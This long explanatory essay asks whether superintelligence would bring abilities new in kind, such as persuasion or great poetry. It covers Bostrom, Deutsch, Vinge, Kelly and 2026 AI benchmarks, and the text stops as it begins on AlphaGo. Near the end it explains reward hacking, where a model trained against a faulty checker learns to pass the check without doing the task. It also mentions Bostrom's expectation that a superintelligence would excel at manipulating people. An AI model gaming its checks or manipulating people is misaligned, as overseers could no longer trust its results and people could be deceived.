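# Whether superintelligence would bring new kinds of ability, such as persuasion, great poetry or new religions

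## What the question asks and what AI does well today

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People now use the word mostly for machines, although Bostrom also discussed enhancing human brains. Artificial intelligence (AI) is already strong in some of these domains, such as pattern recognition, algorithm design and theorem proving, where it has sometimes done better than any person.

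A natural guess is that a superintelligence would do more of what AI already does well, and do it faster. It might also have new kinds of ability, such as talking almost anyone into almost anything, writing poetry as good as the greatest ever written, or founding a religion with millions of followers. A faster theorem prover would change mathematics and engineering, while a machine that could give a whole society new convictions would change politics and perhaps what people live for.

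### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

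Good wanted the machine to handle ordinary language with great ease, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly and partly so that it could later teach the instructor. He also thought people would ask it to translate languages and "perhaps" to produce fine prose and poetry at high speed. His stress on speed leaves open whether the machine's poems would be better than the best human ones or only more plentiful. Even so, this was a bold thing to expect in 1965. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his view that machines were then ahead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people were ahead in imagination. It also includes his failed forecast that somebody would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

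Bostrom is more explicit about what counts as intelligence. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, takes the word to cover the whole range of cognitive capacities, with creativity, social intuition and wisdom alongside what he calls book-smarts. A superintelligence, in this essay, is a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Bostrom expects it to be "super-effective" at persuading and manipulating people, as well as at planning and philosophy. Some of its advantages would come from faster processing and larger memory. Others he calls "qualitative", by which he means better architectures and learning algorithms, and he suspects that these matter more, though they are harder to predict. (The 2014 book turns this into a distinction between three forms of superintelligence.)

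If intelligence includes creativity and social intuition, a superintelligence must by definition surpass people at persuasion and creative work. The essay's definition covers "every significant cognitive domain", but the book's later one covers "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine that wrote mediocre verse and excelled at everything else might still qualify under the book's definition.

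But a definition doesn't determine what engineers will build. They might produce systems that outclass every mathematician and programmer but write only ordinary poetry. Such systems could fall short of superintelligence on Bostrom's definition and still be among the most consequential machines ever made. The abilities might also arrive in an unfamiliar form. A system could persuade through patience and a huge store of facts, with no particular gift for rhetoric, or it could write a million competent poems without writing a great one. So the open question is whether the systems people build will have these abilities, and in what form.

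### A second meaning of the word

In the autumn of 2026 American officials began to use "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and he proposed the new term for government documents. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used it before the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

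Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text of the order, which justifies the change by what today's leading systems can do. Among other things, the order says they can "unlock new forms of creativity". This is close to one of the claims in dispute, and the order's statement of purpose offers no evidence for it.

The legal definition is far more modest. According to the clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which includes spam filters. Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence*, confirms that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of existing law, though legislators may still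 amend it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order gives the science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which puts the deadline at 28 November. On 4 October, Trump also announced a body with the term in its title, under his director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

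Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the president took over an existing technical term. This report keeps Bostrom's sense of the term, and a spam filter falls far short of that.

### What AI systems do well in 2026

Pattern recognition means finding a regularity in examples and applying it to new cases, as a doctor does when reading an X-ray. Most modern AI systems learn regularities without anyone writing them down. A training program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples, and the system then uses the same numbers on new cases. A test named ARC-AGI-1 demands more of this skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test taker must apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the test taker has only those few pairs to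 learn from. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 a verified score of 97.5%.

An algorithm is an exact procedure, like the one children learn for long division. Designing one means finding steps that always lead to the right result, preferably only a few. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a convenient way to measure the work is to count the individual multiplications. The textbook method needs 64 for two four-by-four tables. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. If one treats a four-by-four table as a two-by-two table of blocks and uses his method at both levels, the count is 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model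 proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The system found a method that needs 48 multiplications for tables of complex numbers, a small gain that anyone can check.

A mathematical proof derives a statement from accepted assumptions through steps that a reader can check one at a time. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step mechanically. The most striking current example of AI mathematics is a set of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI produced them with a model it has not released, the same one it had credited a month earlier with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), the manuscripts include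 a result on where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, has no zeros, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

It is too early to count all of this as established mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and the remaining doubt about those is mostly whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text. The others have no such proofs, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Outside mathematicians will need months to go through all 722 papers. It is a separate question whether the correct ones contain new ideas or only use old ones very skilfully.

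The benchmark results are easier to interpret, since the questions have known answers. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to be comparable to research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5%. Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September and later solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so they are not exactly comparable, but the corrections could hardly account for a rise of that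 size. The score does not measure the ability to write proofs, because a system gets credit for the right final answer however it arrived there.

AI has already changed daily work in programming. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People outside the company can't easily audit this figure.

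The evaluation group METR instead uses tasks drawn largely from software work, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled human needs for it. It then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that length was three and a half minutes. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours, because METR's tasks do not measure reliably beyond that point.

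The value of all this code is less clear. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Many ordinary programmers working very fast could also produce more code, so the increase in output alone doesn't show a new kind of ability.

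### Three questions in one

That last remark raises the first of three questions that are often confused in this debate, which is whether the ability is new in kind. Suppose an AI system writes ten thousand fundraising letters in the time a professional needs for one, and raises more money. It may be no better at asking for money. To find out, one would have to give both sides the same time, number of writers and number of letters, and see whether any advantage is left. Here, a "difference in kind" means an advantage that remains under those equal conditions.

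Another question is how far above humans it is possible to go. The answer depends as much on the task as on the intellect. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. In chess, programs play far better than any world champion. It is not obvious which of the two games persuasion or poetry resembles. An ability could be new in kind and still exceed the human best by only a little, while speed alone could put a machine far ahead of humans without any new kind of ability.

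It would also be hard to know whether an AI had a new kind of ability, since tests can be wrong even when questions have definite answers. In June 2026, Epoch released an update addressing errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which experts had written and reviewed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the tests. People can at least find and fix such errors in mathematics and programming, but poetry has no answer key. If a reader finds a machine's poem worse than Keats, that verdict alone can't show whether the poem is worse or the reader missed something in it.

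## Speed, numbers and difference in kind

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect could surpass the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. Whatever its speed, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

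Quality is the hardest of these to define. According to the guide, Bostrom explains it by analogy with the differences between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it. For example, someone who can't recognise faces gains little by looking at one for longer. A quality superintelligence need not be better or faster than people at the things people already do. But Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence*, a short encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

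Each form suits different tasks. Bostrom calls the tasks that a system can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building another system. He thinks all the forms have the same indirect reach, because each could develop the technology to create the others. If so, a machine with no talent for language might still produce great poetry by designing a system that could write it. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives a similar example relevant to persuasion, in which an AI that is very good at AI research might use that ability to build its own social skills.

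The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's claim and finds it odd, at least for an intelligence that is only very fast. Given enough time, such a mind could presumably design new kinds of mind, but only if it started with a grasp of engineering. It would also have to be able to tell whether the new system was any good, and it is harder to judge a poet than a bridge.

### A year in 53 minutes

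Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a gifted person does, but 10,000 times faster. It would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes, a decade in just under nine hours, and a forty-year career in about a day and a half.

The factor of 10,000 is an illustration, not a forecast. Bostrom's own comparisons, as the guide reports them, are larger: electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. But we can't infer how fast a machine would think from the speed of its components, because it might need many more elementary steps than a brain for the same thought.

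A poet who thought 10,000 times faster could finish a draft, put it away for what felt like a month, and come back to it with a fresh eye less than five minutes later. Reading a book that takes a person ten hours would take 3.6 seconds. Most poets would probably write better with that much time, and some would write much better. But the rest of the world would seem frustratingly slow. If a friend took an hour to read the draft, the poet would experience the wait as 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months. Falling in love and burying a parent would still happen at the ordinary pace, unless the poet lived in a simulated world, which is one of the ways Bostrom imagines a fast mind might cope. The poet would also have many more drafts to choose from, but would judge them with the same ear as before.

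A negotiator would gain more. When the other side pauses for three seconds, the fast negotiator has over eight hours to reread the contract, draft twenty replies and consider how the other side would take each one. But the negotiator still has to wait for the other side to speak, and can't talk faster than they can listen. If they sleep on the offer for eight hours, the wait is nine years at the negotiator's speed. A human negotiator with a good team and a week between letters already has many of the same advantages.

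The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells do, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Readers and negotiating partners also take time to respond, so a fast mind can prepare for them with great care but has to wait to find out what they do.

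Adding more minds has a different effect from speeding one up. In the reading-group guide's example, a person running at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. A single fast mind, however, can do whatever a comparable group can do by taking the parts in turn. A possible exception, according to the guide, is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

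Greater numbers may not bring greater art. A participant in the reading group said that the great composers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries trained in one city, Vienna. The participant guessed that there may now be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as many composers, with better training, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. These numbers are rough, and the participants could not agree on an explanation. Some thought that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. The participant who raised the problem thought that audiences have a fixed amount of attention, so most good work goes unrecognised however much of it there is. If either explanation is right, a million artificial composers of ordinary human talent might add little to the list of great works.

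The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already asked whether speed alone is enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a human-equivalent mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity". Even that would be powerful, he argues, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he admits that he can't say precisely what. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." At 10,000 times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in about five weeks, but few people would expect the dog to prove in that time that there are infinitely many primes. If a superintelligence stood to humans as humans stand to dogs, no amount of extra time would let people match it.

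### The argument that only speed and memory can differ

Several people who know a great deal about computation think that no such superintelligence is possible. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of simple rules. He showed that a single machine of this type, a universal one, can imitate all the others if it finds the right instructions on its tape. A widely accepted thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that such a machine can carry out any procedure that can be carried out mechanically at all. The rules are simple enough for a person to follow by hand. In its plainest form the argument then runs:

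1. A human with pencil and paper can carry out any computation.
2. Thinking is computation.
3. So a superintelligence can differ from a human only in speed and memory.

Bostrom (1997) played with this idea in a mailing-list post, *Genius dogs*, arguing that any person of normal intelligence could run the program of a superintelligence, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He then extended the argument to poodles. Someone would train twenty of them to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, copy their brains into an enormous computer, and write the instructions on a virtual tape so that the dogs need not remember anything. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority would decide each step, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. If the instructions described the brain of a human genius, the dogs together would perform feats of genius.

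This is half a joke, but it gives an answer to Vinge's question. Dogs running at high speed could produce human insight if they followed the right program. Vinge himself allowed for something like this, adding in brackets that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the same mathematics to reject the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post, he compares finite automata with Turing machines. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't reliably check, for instance, whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it might have to keep count of more open brackets than it has states. A Turing machine can do this, and as far as anyone knows, no machine that could be built surpasses Turing machines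 in the same way. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. Aaronson grants that a human who thought at 10,000 times the normal rate would be very impressive, but he argues that ordinary people could still follow what such a mind did if they played its history back in extreme slow motion.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, goes further in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a machine that can create understanding and not merely perform a task. He calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. Any universal computer can emulate any other, he argues, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. He adds that technology can equalise both, since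 people could use the same improved hardware to speed up their own thought.

Deutsch adds to this pencil-and-paper argument a claim about what people do with their universal hardware. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Every thinking being has to work this way, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Humans can already do it, and Deutsch calls them universal explainers because he thinks there is no limit to the explanations they can reach this way.

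In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch separates the case into a hardware half and a software half, and says that the range of cognition he has in mind includes art and falling in love as well as science. He argues that if love depended on a special part of the brain that machines lack, or if an AGI had a special part that humans lack, whoever lacked the part could have it added. Any such part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, he says, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job.

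It follows that a superintelligent poet would be a person with a faster brain, a better memory and different interests. Deutsch is sceptical that today's systems are already people of this kind. In answer to a question from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said he would accept a future model as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of why it chose that problem and how it solved it, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Deutsch thinks a person who chooses problems differs in kind from a program that carries out tasks, but he denies that a superintelligence would differ in kind from a person.

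### Carrying out steps and understanding them

The claim about pencil and paper is mathematically true, but it assumes unlimited paper and time. A single high-end AI chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> elementary operations in one second. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to do the same. Kelly also objects that computers are equivalent only if one ignores time, and that in real life a thought's usefulness often depends on how long it takes. In a negotiation, for example, a reply is useful only if it comes before the talks end.

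Deutsch replies that people needn't use pencils, because they can use the same chips as the machine. He makes a similar point about memory in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where he says that a real computer's memory is finite but that for most purposes one never reaches the limit. Patel doubts that engineers could expand human brains so easily, and nobody has yet done it, but this is an objection about engineering. If faster hardware were the only difference between people and a superintelligence, they would differ only in speed, as the argument concludes.

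A more serious gap is that two machines can be capable of running the same programs without running the same ones. Two identical laptops have the same repertoire in Turing's sense, but if one has a chess program and the other has only a spreadsheet, the second will not play chess however fast it runs. People and a superintelligence might differ in the same way. Universality shows that a human could execute the superintelligence's program by hand, but not that the human already thinks like that or would come to after following the steps.

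The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese. Searle wanted to show that a computer following such rules wouldn't understand anything either. That is still disputed, but the point here depends only on the much less controversial claim that the man doesn't learn Chinese by following the rules. In the same way, Bostrom's poodles can run the mind of a genius without any poodle having a clever idea.

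Participants in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of extracts from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, raise the same objection with other examples. One says they could in principle work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write down, but would not understand what the result meant. Another, recalling kindergarten, says a child of that age can learn the symbol manipulations behind advanced physics, one small step at a time, but will have no idea why anyone would perform them and could not rebuild them after forgetting them.

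This defeats the plain version of the argument but not Deutsch's, as another participant pointed out. Deutsch doesn't equate understanding with the ability to execute steps, so his argument depends on the separate claim that humans are universal explainers.

The premise that thinking is computation is disputed. Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose reject it, while Bostrom's post assumes that Penrose is wrong. Kelly argues that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system of the gut, and that a silicon mind would think differently. These objections do little to support the case for superhuman machines. If human thought contains something that no computer can reproduce, people might have kinds of ability that machines lack. Kelly's argument leaves room for a machine with strange abilities, but he agrees that human thinking could be emulated in any material given unlimited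 time and memory.

*Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) is the classic statement of the view that humans can't understand everything. In it, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He writes that monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, just as we may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, for example. Human minds also evolved, with particular strengths and blind spots, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be open to everything. His own candidate for a closed question is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes this question has a perfectly natural answer that people will never be able to grasp.

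*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) describes the mechanism that McGinn later proposed. On his account, people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that combine according to laws, and some problems, such as consciousness and free will, can't be understood this way. The paper's objection is that people may still discover the right theory of something they find baffling. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great success but still argue about what it means.

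In the extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if Rees means brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that humans could never understand these things whatever help they had, then he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch thinks this is no better than an appeal to the supernatural, and that believing in a realm only superhumans can explain is no more justified than believing in the Greek gods.

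I don't think this reply works against McGinn.

McGinn claims that consciousness has an explanation but that humans can't reach it. A different mind might find it easy. To rule that out, Deutsch has to show that any mind that can guess and criticise can reach every explanation. He offers this more as a bold conjecture than as a proof. In the same extracts, he only "tentatively" assumes that the various attributes of human minds arrived together in one jump.

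McGinn's case isn't conclusive either. According to *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019), McGinn acknowledges that cognitive closure is an intuition and not properly an argument. It is also very hard for people to test, because they can't check for something they are unable to think of. McGinn suggests one symptom, a permanent sense of mystery about a problem that people can state but not solve, but ordinary unsolved problems feel like that too.

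Patel then asked about differences among people. He said that over a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could, if they acquired the right culture and wanted to enough. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it badly enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up apart still have very similar IQ scores, which is hard to explain if differences in ability come from culture or choice. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of the twins might lead parents to treat them alike. Even if Deutsch is right about what people could do in principle, a machine could still meet Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence, which depends on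 what humans cannot do in practice.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether humans could understand what a superior mind understands, but poetry and persuasion can affect people who don't understand how they work. A listener can cry at a song without knowing any harmony. A superintelligence might likewise write a poem that moved people by means no human could explain or imitate. Persuasion may even work better when its target doesn't understand the method.

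### Apes, elephants and squirrels

The main positive argument for a difference in kind comes from human evolution. Human brains are not so different from those of other apes, yet humans have mathematics, novels and religions, and no other ape has any of them. Nobody thinks chimpanzees would develop these if they had more time to think or if there were more of them. So a fairly modest change in a brain produced new kinds of ability at least once. Machines could differ from human brains far more than human brains differ from those of other apes, since engineers can edit their software, copy them and add as much hardware as they can afford. On this view, it would be a strange coincidence if the change that produced humans were the last one that could bring new kinds of ability.

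Deutsch accepts much of this. He told Patel that apes could probably run a fully human intellect if somebody could rewire their neurons to hold the program. On this view, the gap between apes and people is in software, and it is enormous. He said that a cat that works out how to jump on a door handle is using a sophisticated program from its genes, whereas even a dull story around a campfire takes creativity. He disagrees only about whether there could be another step like it, because he thinks the human step was to universality and nothing can go beyond that.

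Vinge writes that animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through "what if" questions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this description, part of the difference in kind between humans and animals is a difference in speed, which slightly weakens the analogy.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a more direct objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom says that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase over the whole earlier history of animals had no such effect. An elephant's brain weighs thousands of times as much as a mouse's, but elephants don't rule over mice. A supercomputer might likewise far exceed the human brain in size and complexity without gaining power over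 humans.

Davis is right that a bigger brain doesn't guarantee a new kind of ability. If most past increases brought none, we shouldn't assume that the next will, but his example doesn't show that it won't. There may be thresholds where a small increase changes a great deal, after long stretches of growth that changed little. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level, or where it would be. His objection is also about power over the world, and an ability can be new without making its owner powerful. For example, an advance that added little power might still produce extraordinary poems.

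In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom used a popular version of the analogy, in which people are to superintelligence as gorillas are to people. A 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus argues that the comparison conveys helplessness but doesn't identify which capacities would put a machine in the human position. This criticism is fair, because anyone who uses the analogy still has to say what a superintelligence could do. Persuasion is an obvious candidate, and it can be examined separately.

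Kelly rejects the single scale of intelligence on which the comparison depends, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. In a debate on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring better gadgets but no omnipotent superintelligence.

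Kelly expects plenty of new kinds of ability. Human engineers learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has, and he thinks they will also invent ways of thinking not found in nature. He denies only that any one machine would be better than people at everything, because making a design good for one purpose means giving something up elsewhere.

One can reply that minds can be ranked even if intelligence has many dimensions. A mind that is better than another in every dimension people care about is better overall, and Bostrom's definition requires nothing more. Kelly's point about trade-offs is strongest when resources are fixed. A squirrel's brain has to fit in one small skull, but a data centre can run a poet, a lawyer and a chess engine side by side and send each question to the right one. Some of Kelly's other claims from 2017 now look wrong. For example, he wrote that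 no measure of AI performance was growing exponentially, which METR's estimates of task length have since contradicted. He may still be right that progress will be uneven, so a machine could be far above humans in mathematics and only level with them in poetry.

A further objection to the comparison between apes and humans is that culture did what is being credited to individual brains. The economist Robin Hanson is a well-known defender of this view. A single human raised without language, tools or teachers would not be very impressive, and the people of 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but none of their science. Deutsch also stresses that for hundreds of thousands of years people who were capable of innovation hardly innovated at all, and he concludes that human brains evolved because they were good at preserving what earlier generations knew. A participant in the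 discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the next leap to come from greater general intelligence rather than from better ways to store and pass on information.

If culture accounts for most of the difference between apes and humans, that leap may be impossible to repeat, because learning from others can begin only once. AI systems already start with much of what humans have written down.

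Part of the answer is that culture needs brains that can take it in. Apes live near people without acquiring their culture, so something about the individual human mind must have come first. Another participant pointed out that stone-age humans spread over the whole planet, as chimpanzees never did, which suggests a large advantage even before cities and writing. Machines might also be better at culture than humans. A person spends years learning what a teacher knows, while a program can be copied with its skills intact, and according to the guide to Bostrom's book, some AI systems could share memories directly. That would be an advantage of the collective form, though, and it isn't obvious that a million copies with perfect communication would write a better sonnet than one.

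### Making speed, copies and output equal

None of these arguments settles whether a difference in kind is possible. But one can look for such a difference in a particular case by holding time, number of minds and output equal, as in the fundraising example.

Each condition prevents a different false impression, and the one on output is the simplest. Suppose a machine and a poet have exactly the same talent, but the machine writes 1,000 poems and the poet writes one. The chance that the machine wrote the best of the 1,001 poems is 1,000 in 1,001, or 99.9%. An anthology editor who saw only the winning poem might conclude that the machine was the better poet. If each wrote one poem, the chance would be one half. A persuader can likewise seem more skilled by sending a thousand messages and reporting the one that worked, or by giving the listener more words and facts in the same number of minutes.

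If an AI negotiator uses a hundred copies of itself to argue over each reply, the fair comparison is with a team of people, not one person. Speed is harder to equalise, since nobody can run a human brain 10,000 times faster, but a test can give the human negotiator a day for each reply, or a poet as many months as the poet wants. If the machine is still ahead when more time no longer improves the human's work, speed can't explain its lead. Researchers have compared AI with expert human persuaders in tests that partly follow this approach.

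The test is easier to pass than the one implied by Vinge's dog example. A chess grandmaster beats a club player at equal speed, so by this definition they differ "in kind", although most people would just call the grandmaster better. For a difference like that between dogs and humans, the weaker side would have to fall short no matter how much extra time, help and practice it got. A machine can also tie with the best humans because the task leaves no room to do better, as in noughts and crosses, and such a tie doesn't show what the machine could do at other tasks.

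Memory is deliberately missing from the list. People in such a test may use notes and libraries as usual, but they aren't given a machine's recall. Suppose an AI mediator can keep every letter of a ten-year dispute in view at once, and therefore notices a possible compromise that the best human mediators miss even with months to read the file. The AI would still have that advantage under the test's conditions, so it would count as a difference in kind, although Deutsch would attribute it to memory and expect technology to remove it.

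## Pattern recognition, search and the checking of results

A chess program considers many possible moves and picks the one that seems to lead to the best position. One view is that poets and persuaders do the same. A poet thinks of many lines and throws most of them away, and a persuader thinks of several things to say and chooses the one this listener will probably take best. On this view, persuasion and poetry are forms of pattern recognition and search, and machines that keep improving at those will get better at everything else too.

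Any text is a choice among all possible texts, so in a weak sense one can always describe writing as a search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, gives the number of possible positions as about 10<sup>47</sup> in chess and 10<sup>71</sup> in shogi, its Japanese relative. A poem of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10<sup>400</sup> forms, nearly all of them gibberish. No computer could check them all, so the search has to start from good suggestions, and something has to recognise a good poem among them. Calling poetry "search" explains very little without an account of how a machine could do both.

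### Proposing and judging

A language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random but favouring those its training made more probable. Either the system or something outside it can judge the output. A "checker" here means anything that signals to a system that an output is good, such as a proof verifier, a game result, a reader's rating or a sale.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, so the system has a 63% chance of finding at least one success. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%.

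Now suppose that the checker also passes 1% of the failures. On average, 1,000 attempts include one success and 999 failures, and about ten of the failures get through, so only about 9% of the accepted outputs are good. More attempts don't raise this share, because they add good and bad outputs in the same proportion. With a better proposer that succeeded once in ten attempts, 1,000 attempts would give 100 good outputs and nine bad ones that passed, so about 92% of the accepted outputs would be good.

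Reinforcement learning is a way of getting a better proposer out of a checker. For a language model it works roughly like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at each of many problems.
2. The checker scores every attempt.
3. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable and attempts like the low-scoring ones less so.
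4. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Many versions of the method also improve the judging by training a second component, often called a critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. Training corrects the critic whenever its prediction differs from the real score. A system with a good critic can detect early that a line of thought is unlikely to succeed.

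All of this depends on accurate scores. With the faulty checker above, about ten of every eleven rewarded attempts in the first cycle are failures. Training then makes such failures more common, and the model may become very good at passing the check without becoming better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

As with FrontierMath, even a reliable check of the final answer does not check the reasoning behind it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this point but also reports cases where reasoning improved. On the hardest level of a well-known set of mathematics problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, and both of the paper's measures of reasoning quality also rose. The paper suggests that reasoning tends to improve when the task is hard enough to require it.

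### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

Board games are the clearest case of results that can be checked perfectly. The rules immediately determine who has won, with almost no computation, and no clever play can make a loss count as a win.

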